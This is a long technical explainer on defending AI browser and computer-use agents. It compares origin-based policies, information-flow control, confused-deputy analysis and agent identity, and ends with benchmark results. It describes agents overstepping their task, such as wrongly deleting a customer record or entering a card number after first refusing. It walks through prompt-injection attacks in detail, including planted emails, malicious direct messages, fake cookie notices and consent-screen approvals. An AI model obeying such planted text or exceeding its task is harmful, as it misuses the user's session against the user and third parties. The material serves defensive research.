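The office worker's chat starts with an empty list of origins. When the agent opens the inbox, mail.example.com goes on the list. The agent can still open messages, but the harness blocks the customer database because it is on another origin, so the errand ends with no records changed. Starting with the database doesn't help, because the agent then can't open the inbox. If the worker attaches both pages at the start, the list has two origins and the agent can only answer in text.

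The rules do keep the attacker's email from steering the agent to the payments site or to a website the attacker runs. But the webmail's send button belongs to the mail origin, so the agent could still forward the worker's correspondence to the attacker, even though the policy blocks the honest task in this example. Trail of Bits presents the policy as a long-term proposal that needs more research. For now, the company advises running the agent's tools in an isolated browser without the user's cookies, and admits that this removes much of the convenience people want.

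*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) proposes a less drastic version, SOPGuard, which attaches origins to individual pieces of data instead of to the whole chat. When the agent is about to write data from one origin into a page on another, the harness pauses for the user's approval. Wang and colleagues reason that this approval turns an automatic transfer into deliberate copying, which the ordinary policy has always allowed.

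They also show that data can cross origins without an attacker. Suppose a page embeds another site in an iframe, and the user asks the agent to summarise everything visible and put the summary in a text box on the page. The agent will copy the embedded site's data into the outer page, though the user never meant to move data between sites.

The hard part is working out the origins of text that the agent writes itself. New text should carry all the origins of the data used to produce it, so a note based on an email and a customer record should carry both. A cautious harness assumes that the agent used everything it has read so far. But if the agent reads the inbox and then copies a postcode from one customer record to another, the harness would treat the postcode as partly from the inbox and raise a false alarm.

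SOPGuard therefore has the model identify which earlier data it used. This reduces the false alarms but makes the system depend on the model's judgement again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write text to mislead the model.

The office worker would see a confirmation for every change of phone number, since every number comes from the mail origin. The confirmation names the two origins, which are the same whether the update is legitimate or changes someone else's record. The worker therefore couldn't detect that attack from the confirmation, just as they couldn't from an approval box showing only the new number.

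### Labels for trust and permitted readers

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and these labels can express more than a web address. In 1976, Dorothy Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls govern who can open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. In Denning's model, every file or variable has a security class, and a rule specifies which classes may flow into which others. Information computed from several sources gets a combined class that keeps all their restrictions. In Denning's example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a result that mixes medical and financial information may go only to a place cleared for both.

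Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt the idea to AI agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. Each piece of data has a label for trust, either trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. When data mix, the result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people allowed to read every part. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both:

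{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose a customer called Ana emails the office worker. Ana and the worker may read the email, while the worker and the sales team may read Ana's record in the database. If the agent writes a note that draws on both, only the worker may read it.

Before each action, the harness checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as editing a record, only if everything that led to the action is trusted.
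- **Reader rule:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

After the model reads an email from a stranger, the harness treats the model's later output as untrusted, because the harness can't determine which parts of the input influenced it. The trust rule then blocks any consequential action. The harness doesn't have to detect that the email is malicious, so rewording the email doesn't help an attacker, though it might help against the filters that Willison criticises. The reader rule alone gives weaker protection, because it would stop an attacker from obtaining the customer list but would not stop them from having a false phone number entered.

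Applied this simply, the trust rule also blocks the legitimate task, because the agent can't edit the database after reading its first customer email. FIDES and a related design called CaMeL, which Trail of Bits attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planning model works from the user's request. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the email and extracts the phone number. The harness stores the number under a placeholder, which the planning model can use to enter the number in a form without seeing it. CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

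When the untrusted text is stored separately, a policy can set different rules for each part of an action. Costa and colleagues give the example of sending a message, where the recipient must come from trusted data but the text may draw on an untrusted web page. In the office worker's errand, a similar policy could let the agent take the new number from the email but require it to choose the record based on a verified sender address. A customer could then change their own number but not anyone else's, which comparing origins cannot guarantee.

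Some tasks are harder to divide. The worker asked for "anything new", and if a customer emails to request a second delivery address, the planner needs information about the email's content to choose the right action. Costa and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user asks the agent to do everything due today on a to-do list. Once the planner reads the text, the trust rule applies again.

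FIDES partly solves this problem by limiting the second model's answer to a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. A policy may accept such an answer, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. The answer can still be wrong, so an attacker who gets a false "yes" may steer the agent between options the planner has already allowed.

Data can also leak through an action that depends on it, which Denning called an implicit flow. If a program changes one value only when another value is zero, anyone who sees the first value learns something about the second, even when the program leaves the first unchanged. Suppose the worker's agent visits a debt collector's website only when a customer's account is overdue. The debt collector could infer the debt from the visit, even though the agent sent no customer data. FIDES does not prevent these leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that full prevention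 would be too restrictive, because it would in effect stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had read something private.

### The argument over origins

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) argues that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users of browser agents. It proposes information-flow control instead.

To show that the policy isn't sufficient, they describe a leak inside a single social network. An attacker's direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile, which exposes the address without sending it to another site. Trail of Bits found a similar weakness on Instagram, where its malicious direct message led the agent to collect the user's contact names and snippets of other messages. The company's proposed policy would stop the agent from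 sending these to an outside website, but not from sending them through Instagram's own chat, which Trail of Bits lists as another way to get data out.

Zverev and colleagues argue that the policy isn't necessary either, because many legitimate tasks require moving data between sites. In their example, a user asks an agent to check a discount on a deal website against the normal price on a shopping search engine. The agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. This is harmless, but SOPGuard would interrupt to ask for approval. The office worker's errand also requires moving data between sites.

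An origin identifies the site that served a page, but not who wrote each part of it or who may read it. A shop's page can contain the shop's own product description, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's saved card. If the harness treats the whole page as trusted, a malicious review could trigger a purchase, but if it treats the whole page as untrusted, the user has to approve every purchase. SPIDES therefore needs a label on each part of the page, and Zverev and colleagues concede that only the website's operator can supply accurate ones. An email tool can report whether a sender is authenticated, but a browser agent reading webmail gets a page whose only ready-made label is its origin.

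The best argument for origins is that browsers already derive them from each page's address, even on sites whose owners have given no thought to agents. Iqbal notes that websites adopt even established security measures slowly and incompletely. Site operators also can't label everything on their pages, because advertisers and other third parties add material while the page is running, and operators don't always know what that material is.

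Zverev and colleagues reply that security labels would resemble the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, and that most operators would find the extra work manageable. But mistakes matter more with security labels, because SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a page as trusted and public if the user trusts the site. If a shop forgets to label its reviews, the agent will treat a stranger's review as the shop's own text.

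Origins are easy to obtain but can be misleading. When an advertiser's script writes directly into a page, the browser treats the result as part of the host site. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. This error affects products that rely on origins, such as Chrome's agent, whose version of this boundary is called Agent Origin Sets. The agent hides iframes that come from origins unrelated to the task, but Iqbal points out that text that a third party's script writes into the main page passes the check.

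Iqbal proposes recording which script created or changed each element, a method that needs no help from the site. The method assumes that whatever the site's server delivers is trustworthy. The attacker's email reaches the office worker through the mail server, so it would count as the webmail site's own content.

SPIDES also still depends partly on origins. It defines permitted readers as the user plus a set of websites, so it can't distinguish between two people on the same site. In the social network example, its reader rule would allow the agent to type the recovery address into the public profile, and only the trust rule would stop it from saving the change. Likewise, the labels don't distinguish a colleague from an attacker if both receive mail through the worker's webmail.

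How much this dispute matters to a company depends on who runs the websites its agents use. If the office worker's company built its own customer database, it could label the fields that customers fill in. It probably can't do that on its webmail or payments site, where the harness may be able to track data only by origin.

### On the desktop

Both approaches rely on software that can identify where content came from, and a desktop agent often has none. A screenshot shows the inbox, a spreadsheet and a system dialog as pixels, without recording the source of each. A harness that controls a browser can look up the address of the page on screen, but a spreadsheet program has no such address. SPIDES reads text descriptions of web pages and doesn't work with screenshots.

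Actions are also harder to check. When an agent calls an email tool, the harness can compare the named recipient with the permitted readers. But the same click at a point on the screen might log in to an account, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues add that desktop applications and system dialogs offer "no equivalent protocol layer to intercept", whereas a browser agent's actions pass through web requests that software can inspect.

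Their own design for computer-use agents therefore leaves out data labels and keeps only the separation between a planning model and a model that looks at the screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can't add an action to the plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can still lead the agent down the branch for closing cookie notices, where the click opens the attacker's website.

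If the office worker exports the customer list, the file normally has no record of which database it came from or who may read it. Trail of Bits' rule that every file is a separate origin is cautious, but it treats two exports from the same database as unrelated, so an agent that had opened both could make no further requests.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends information-flow control to files. It covers the shell, the program through which an agent runs typed commands, and stores each file's label with the file so the label is still there in a later session. Without stored labels, the harness would have to treat old files as the worst case and ask for approval more often.

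Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so the system tracks which files and websites the command reads while it runs. It holds back any changes to files until it has checked them against the labels. A network request can't be undone, so the system checks it before allowing it. These checks cover only shell commands. If the agent opens the exported customer list in a spreadsheet program and pastes the rows into an email by clicking, the transfer bypasses the checks.

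## Asking whose authority an action uses

An agent can enter an accurately labeled phone number in the wrong customer's record. The database accepts the change because the office worker whose session the agent is using may edit every record. A security team can examine that permission by asking, for each action, whose authority the agent is using and who chose the target. Programmers faced this problem before the web existed.

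### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

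The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Its authority to change the file came from Tymshare, the file's name came from the user, and nothing checked that the two belonged together. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the user and had no way to specify whose authority to use for a given file.

The obvious fixes all fail. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory blocks people who have good reason to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to its home directory blocks anyone with legitimate access there. Barring it from writing only to the billing file leaves the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare's rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers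 wrote it and became unsafe only when someone later gave it the extra permission. A browser agent can also become less safe without any change to its software when its user signs in to another site.

Tymshare then let the compiler choose, for each file, between its own permission and the user's. A request to open the billing file with the user's permission would correctly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users give the compiler a capability for the file where they want the output, so a user with no right to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it.

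### The office worker's agent as a deputy

The office worker's agent gets its authority from the worker's session, and it learns from an email which record to change. When the attacker's email names another customer's record, the agent uses the worker's right to edit to make a change the attacker could not have made alone.

Tymshare's choice of authorities would help here if the agent could ask the database to make the change with the sender's rights. The database would then refuse unless the record was the sender's own. Most customer databases can't do this because they hold no information about what each customer may edit. A capability might be a private link that opens only one customer's record. The attacker couldn't supply a link to someone else's record, but a customer with such a link could make the change without the worker's agent.

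A browser agent is easier to misuse than the compiler. Tymshare's user misused only the name of the debugging output file, whereas an email can also change what the agent does. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) separates two cases. In the first, the user asks only for a summary, and a note on the page leads the agent to approve a stranger's access to the account. In the second, the user asks the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplies the web address that will receive the account's billing events. The user asked for that kind of work but did not choose the address. The false phone number resembles the second case, and it is harder to notice than an unrequested approval because the attacker has supplied one detail of an action the worker wanted.

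### Genuine forms and genuine clicks

Hossen describes cross-site request forgery as the web's best-known example of a confused deputy, since a malicious page chooses the request and the browser supplies the cookies. Websites usually defend against it by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting any submission without it. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the value, so the page can't produce a valid request.

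An agent doesn't need to forge a request, because it can open the database's own form, type in the number and press "Save". The browser then submits the secret value with the rest of the form. The defence accepts the request because it came from the genuine form, which doesn't record where the agent got the idea.

The defence against clickjacking fails for a similar reason. In clickjacking, a malicious page embeds a genuine site in a disguised iframe, so that a person who thinks they are pressing one button presses another. Sites can block other pages from embedding them, but this does not help when an agent follows a link, because the link opens the genuine site directly rather than in an iframe.

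The most serious case may be the consent screen, where a signed-in person decides whether an outside application may use their account. Attackers already register their own applications and trick people into pressing "Approve" on the real screen. The screen protects the account only if the account holder makes the decision, but an agent in the session can press the button instead. The approval also outlasts the agent's task, so if the worker's agent lets an attacker's application read the company mail, the application can keep reading it without the agent.

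### Two meanings of "confused deputy"

Researchers now use Hardy's term for two different situations. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, apply it to an agent that has more rights than the user who commands it. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, because it does administrative work there. Let R be the set of permissions, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for which

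(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions and used its own.

An agent in the office worker's browser can't meet this condition, because it reaches the database through the worker's session and the worker can open anything there that the agent can. Siu and colleagues would class the malicious email as indirect prompt injection, which has a separate condition in their account. The agent must follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task.

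Browser researchers use the term "confused deputy" more broadly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) calls an agentic browser "a textbook confused deputy" because it holds the user's cookies and sessions, and text from a web page can lead it to use them against the user. Hossen describes the same arrangement, with the page's author in the role of Hardy's compiler user.

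Siu and colleagues' formula also fits this broader meaning if the email's sender replaces the user. The sender may not edit another customer's record, and the agent may. Either way, someone gets the agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. The difference lies in whose rights the team compares with the agent's, and it affects which checks are worth having:

| | Agent has more rights than its user | Agent has exactly its user's rights |
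|---|---|---|
| Who misuses the agent | The user | Someone whose text the agent reads |
| Typical deployment | A company assistant with its own account that serves many employees | An agent in one person's signed-in browser |
| Useful check | Does the user have the right to do this? | Did the user choose this, or does whoever chose it have the right? |

In the office worker's browser, a check of the user's rights would always pass, because the worker is allowed to edit any record and make any payment. Some deployments need to check both the user's rights and where the instruction came from. If a team shares a browser signed in as its manager, a junior colleague could ask the agent for something only the manager is allowed to see, and a stranger's email could also misdirect the agent.

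The false phone number is hard to classify even under the separate definition of prompt injection. The worker asked the agent to update phone numbers, so the change may appear to serve the task. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. Buying the ingredients serves the task, but they count this as a breach because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formal definition of a secure action doesn't support that judgment, because it requires every action to serve the task and allows instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the action does. The source of an instruction therefore never affects whether an action counts as secure. To catch the false phone number, a team has to check who chose the record as well as whether the change fits the task.

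Such a check must identify which text the model acted on. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal function that real defences can only approximate.

### What a service can tell from a session

The service that receives the agent's requests has even less information. When the agent saves a customer record, the database receives a valid cookie and a completed form. These identify the worker's account, but neither they nor the database's log shows who initiated the change. At most, the database might detect that the clicks are unusually fast or come from an unfamiliar computer.

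*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that companies may struggle to distinguish a customer's agent from the customer, especially when people share their passwords with agents. It also criticises the common practice of running an agent under a person's local user account. The agent can then impersonate that person with broad access, and the organisation loses reliable evidence of who did what.

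A service can require a sign that the person is present, such as a fingerprint or a code. A code sent by email would be a poor choice for the office worker, whose agent reads the inbox. Even a fingerprint shows only that the person approved something, which they may have misunderstood. Irshad and colleagues point out that agents often write their own confirmation messages, using text that an attacker may have influenced. They propose that the browser build the message from the form it is about to submit and display it where web pages can't alter it. The worker would then see the name of the record the agent was about to change.

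Their design also shows whether each detail came from the user's instruction or from a page. Like SOPGuard's confirmations, this information would help little with this errand.

Even if a service could recognise agents reliably, it would still lack information about what their users had asked for. Hossen therefore tests a design in which, before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the approvals the task covers.

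### Giving the agent its own identity

The main alternative to session inheritance is to give the agent its own identity. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Much of the technology exists already. The OAuth standard lets a service give an application a token, a digital pass with limited permissions, so the user doesn't have to share a password. NIST favours short-lived tokens that carry narrow permissions and work only at the intended service.

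For the office worker's errand, the company could give the agent its own account in the customer database. The account might let it read records and edit contact details, but not delete or export anything. The database's log would show which changes the agent made and for whom. If something went wrong, an administrator could suspend the agent's account while the worker kept working. The agent would have no account on the payments site, so the malicious email couldn't get it to move the company's money.

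The email could still cause the agent to put a false phone number in another customer's record. The task requires permission to edit phone numbers, and nobody knows in advance which customers will write in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists this problem of how to give an agent the least access it needs when its actions are hard to predict among its open questions. It also lists how to decide whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources.

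A separate account can also bring new problems, because administrators may give it access that some of its users lack. This creates the condition Siu and colleagues describe. To prevent it, a service has to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

Many websites also don't offer a suitable account for an agent. People use browser agents partly because the agents work on sites designed for humans, where the customer's own login may be the only one available. The office worker's company can create accounts in its own database, but it probably can't get its payments provider to create a limited one for an agent. NIST considers consumer services the harder case because companies have little control over the agents their customers use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity.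 NIST expects people to keep sharing their own credentials with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

NIST's own project is still at the planning stage. The concept paper came out in February 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. In November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of the comments and invited more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The centre had not yet drafted a project description. It plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

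The concept paper limits the initial work to agents inside organisations, where there is more control over both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources and leaves public-facing and personal agents for possible later rounds. The agent's use of the customer database would fit this scope better than its visits to outside websites. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's blog series on the subject in October.

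Internet standards groups are working on the same problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that it came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents and how this affects the people the agents act for. An identifier that helps a database's operators investigate a false phone number could also help unrelated websites recognise the same worker's agent.

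### The agent as an insider

Satya Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". He recommends precautions like those used for employees, such as limiting the models' access and logging what they do. The controls should sit outside the model so that it can't bypass them, and no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

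According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely adds that a company doesn't let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant.

Treating the agent as a fallible insider also covers harm that needs no outside attacker. Suppose the office worker's agent notices two customers with the same name while updating phone numbers, wrongly decides that they are duplicates, and deletes one. A team that looked only for confused deputies would miss this, because no outsider misdirected the agent and the worker has the right to delete records. Siu and colleagues call the general problem task drift, and give the example of an agent that adds a new pan to the cart while buying ingredients. Agents have also exceeded their tasks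 in real use. A company that takes this view might withhold the right to delete, whether it feared an attack or a mistake.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines one form of this harm, a "control incident", as significant actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies or security measures when neither the operator nor an adversary directed them. Deleting the customer might qualify if the company had limited the agent to phone numbers and addresses. The email attack would not, because an adversary directed it. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies think it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

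Nadella's version includes both cases but is much less specific. The essay doesn't define "compromised", describe what an attacker can do, or explain how much access suits a particular task. It presents no test results. Nadella acknowledges that more advanced models will need containment technology that the industry has not yet standardised.

The essay also doesn't discuss browsers or sessions, where the comparison with an employee is weakest. An employer can limit or suspend an employee's account, but an agent with an inherited session has no account of its own, so suspending the account also locks out the worker whose session it uses. The company can log the agent's actions in the harness and stop it from there, but that doesn't revoke access the agent has already granted. If the agent approved an attacker's application an hour earlier, someone still has to find and revoke that approval.

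## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

Researchers measure how often an agent obeys a malicious page by building the page, giving the agent an ordinary task and recording what it does. They then calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate applies only to the attacker, agent and test that produced it. For example, SOPGuard, the defence that prompts the user before data crosses between websites, let no attacks through in its developers' test but more than half in a later one.

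### What attack rates depend on

The harness can affect an agent's security about as much as the choice of model. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six open-source harness configurations with each of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Attack success ranged from 20% to 42% across harnesses, averaged over the models, and from 23% to 42% across models, averaged over the harnesses.

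The test had 505 attack tasks on web pages that the researchers controlled: 158 prompt injections, 187 deceptive page designs (such as misleading pop-ups and preselected options), and 160 harmful requests typed by the user. The overall attack success rate was 32.55%. The rates for prompt injection (33.5%) and deceptive design (35.3%) are more relevant to signed-in sessions, where a malicious user isn't the main concern.

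An agent that doesn't carry out an attack may have resisted it or may have been unable to operate the page. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task that needed the same clicks and typing. If the agent failed at both, they left that attack out of the rate. This matters most for Agent-E, the harness with the lowest attack success rate, because it could perform only 61% of the harmless tasks. Skyvern 2.0 could perform 85%, and attacks on it succeeded about twice as often. If the rate included every attack, it would be roughly 12% for Agent-E and 36% for Skyvern 2.0. Agent-E's rate would then be low partly because it often can't operate the page, a problem its developers are presumably trying to fix.

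A model that does well in one harness may do worse in another. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than any other model overall, but inside Agent-E it resisted 75%, while the older GPT-4o resisted 84%. GPT-4o resisted 43% inside Skyvern 2.0. In a statistical model of all the results, the harness, the AI model and the combination of the two all had strong effects on resistance. A security team therefore can't assume that a model's score in one product applies to another.

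Wu and colleagues also changed parts of the harnesses to see which ones protected against attacks, using GPT-4o and a sample of 100 web attacks. Agent-E normally passes the model only the text and controls that seem relevant to the task. Removing this filter lowered the share of attacks stopped at the page-reading stage from 57% to 51%. Giving Agent-E's planning model the user's original request had a larger effect. The planner had relied on another model's version of the task, into which a malicious page could insert a step. When it could compare that version with the original request, it stopped 44% of the attacks that reached it, up from 19%.

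Some of the failures involved no injected text. In one test, agents entered a credit card number in a course-selection form because the field for it looked like part of the form. With the SeeAct harness, attacks of this kind succeeded in 50% of attempts, about the same rate as explicit injections. Judging by the logs, obvious attack phrases sometimes seemed to make the model more cautious, and the out-of-place field contained no such phrases. This supports the earlier criticism of threat models that concentrate on prompt injection.

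An agent that refuses a request once may still comply later. When a job application asked for a card number at the end, Skyvern 1.0 first refused to enter it. The agent then failed to notice that the application had gone through and kept retrying. After several attempts, it treated the card number as necessary and entered it, although its instructions not to give out sensitive information had not changed.

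Attacks succeeded in 16.9% of attempts against Claude Computer Use and 15.1% against Gemini Computer Use, lower rates than against most of the open-source agents. But the researchers used only kinds of attack that at least two earlier papers had shown to work, and developers may have trained their models on similar examples. An attacker who tailors the text to one product could succeed more often. *SIR* (2026) found that, against three desktop agents, attacks that a program revised based on failed attempts succeeded more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks.

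The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, had 306 cases on imitations of five services, including Amazon, a messaging app and an email client. A person would probably have noticed the malicious text on the screen, but the researchers assumed that nobody was watching. On some services, attacks succeeded in up to 51% of attempts against desktop agents and up to 100% against browser agents. Developers have since replaced the models behind those agents, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

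With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that the attacker's instruction seems more plausible when it resembles the user's request. The office worker's errand is closer to replying, since the worker expects the agent to act on what the emails contain. Long tasks may also carry more risk. In *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeded in 50% of short tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab and 67% of long ones.

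Cao and colleagues also added a warning about such attacks to the agents' standing instructions. The warning lowered the attacks' success rate for some combinations of model and service and raised it for others. The defences in the next three experiments instead put a check outside the model, and each enforces a different frame.

### Asking before data crosses origins

SOPGuard extends the same-origin policy to the agent. To test it, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench in June 2026. In each test, the user first asks the agent to do something on a page that holds private information, such as an inbox or a bank account, and then gives it a task on a second site, such as commenting on a Reddit thread or filling in a Google form. An attacker has planted text on the second page to get the agent to write the private information, which is still in its history, into that page.

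SOPBench tests a narrower threat than the one facing the office worker. Its attacker only needs the agent to repeat something it has already read, while the email to the office worker could make the agent open an account it has not yet visited.

Wang and colleagues used mostly synthetic pages, which GPT-5.4 generated in ten categories of private page and five categories of page where the agent could post, giving 50 combinations. They ran each combination 100 times on three open-source browser agents. They also tested two commercial browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's since-retired Atlas, by hand, three times per combination. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker had asked for.

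Leaks were common in every browser, but the rates varied widely. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks moved personnel data into a Reddit comment in 3% of runs. Most kinds of private data ended up in a Google form in every run, perhaps because agents ordinarily enter information into forms. Atlas leaked data in 99 of its 150 runs.

Leaks from email to Reddit in BrowserOS rose from 28% to 68% when a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and kept the versions that worked best. A low leak rate with handwritten text may therefore be a poor guide to the rate when an attacker has time to experiment.

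Data also crossed origins without an attacker. In the iframe example, where the user asks for a summary of everything visible, BrowserOS copied the embedded site's data into the outer page in every run. No data crossed when the agent visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, with no planted text, so the leak came from the page combining two sites rather than from a general tendency to mix up tasks.

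Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, where it keeps a database of the origin of everything the agent reads. After each response, the model identifies any new information and its sources to record in the database. The harness checks the database before the agent types into a page.

With SOPGuard running, the violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Wang and colleagues define a violation as a transfer made without the user's authorisation, so a malicious transfer that the user approves doesn't count. The experiment therefore shows that SOPGuard reliably interrupted unauthorised transfers, but not that people would make the right decision when interrupted.

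The result also depends on the model reporting its sources correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the model's list of origins with a list made by people. The score was the number of origins on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If the office worker's agent wrote a note based on the inbox and the customer database but listed only the database, the score would be 1/2. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower.

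The effect of a mistake depends on where the text goes next. If the agent typed that note into the database, the harness would detect no foreign origin and give no warning. It would still warn if the agent typed the note into a third site, because the database is foreign there too.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to cause such mistakes on purpose. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases. Handwritten attempts had almost no effect, and automatically improved ones raised the violation rate slightly but took many more trials. The same text has to make the model both leak the data and misreport where the data came from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

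SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and had no detectable effect on how many the agent completed. The experiment did not measure how much money the model's extra work cost.

The comparison included five programs that try to detect malicious text planted in pages. One missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of harmless ones, depending on the site. Another missed 41% to 64% of the attacks. None had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. SOPGuard avoids this problem because it doesn't have to decide whether the text on a page is malicious, but it leaves the decision about the transfer to the user.

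### Hiding untrusted text from the model

SPIDES, the information-flow design that Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, interrupts the user for different reasons. The user lists the sites they trust, and the harness uses those sites' labels to decide what the model may see. The model gets a text outline of each page, with numbered placeholders for anything untrusted or private, such as a stranger's review or the user's saved card on a shop's page.

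The model can use the contents behind a placeholder in two ways. It can pass them to a second model, as in FIDES, and get the answer back as another placeholder. Or it can request to see them, in which case the harness treats everything the first model does for the rest of the task as influenced by them and restricts it accordingly.

The harness can't predict what a click will do, so it applies the same rule to every click, page load and form submission on a trusted site. The action goes ahead only if no untrusted text has influenced it. The agent may also type without submitting if no untrusted text was involved, or if the site is allowed to read the typed text. If an action fails its rule, the harness prompts the user. It always blocks the agent from running its own code in a page.

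These rules don't require knowing where the user is signed in, because SPIDES assumes that the user may be signed in to every trusted site and to no other. If the user has an account on a site that isn't on the trusted list, the harness treats the private data there as public. Zverev and colleagues considered tracking sessions but found it difficult, because a session can start through another site's login service or through a cookie that several related sites share.

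The office worker would probably see many approval requests. The agent has to find the right customer record, and only the email indicates which one that is. If the agent asks to see the email, every later click on the webmail or database site needs approval, including the click that opens the next message. If it leaves the email hidden and puts the customer's name into the database's search box as a placeholder, submitting the search also needs approval.

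To test the design, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the trusted list and wrote the labels themselves. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to cause an action the user didn't authorise, and half to leak private data. The malicious content appears on websites the attacker runs, in posts on trusted sites and in iframes.

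The results of most prompt injection tests depend partly on how susceptible the model is. MicroNet largely removes that factor. In 50 of its 56 attacks, as soon as the attacker's instruction reaches the main model, the test software replaces the model's next actions with a sequence chosen to achieve the attacker's goal, so the test measures how much damage the harness prevents after the model has been compromised. The other six attacks supply false information instead of instructions, and for these MicroNet uses the model's real responses.

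They ran the benchmark five times with each of five models. They reported attack success separately for the two kinds of attack, and task completion separately for tasks that did and didn't depend on what the agent read. Combining those figures by the number of cases gives these averages:

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeding, SPIDES | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
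|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
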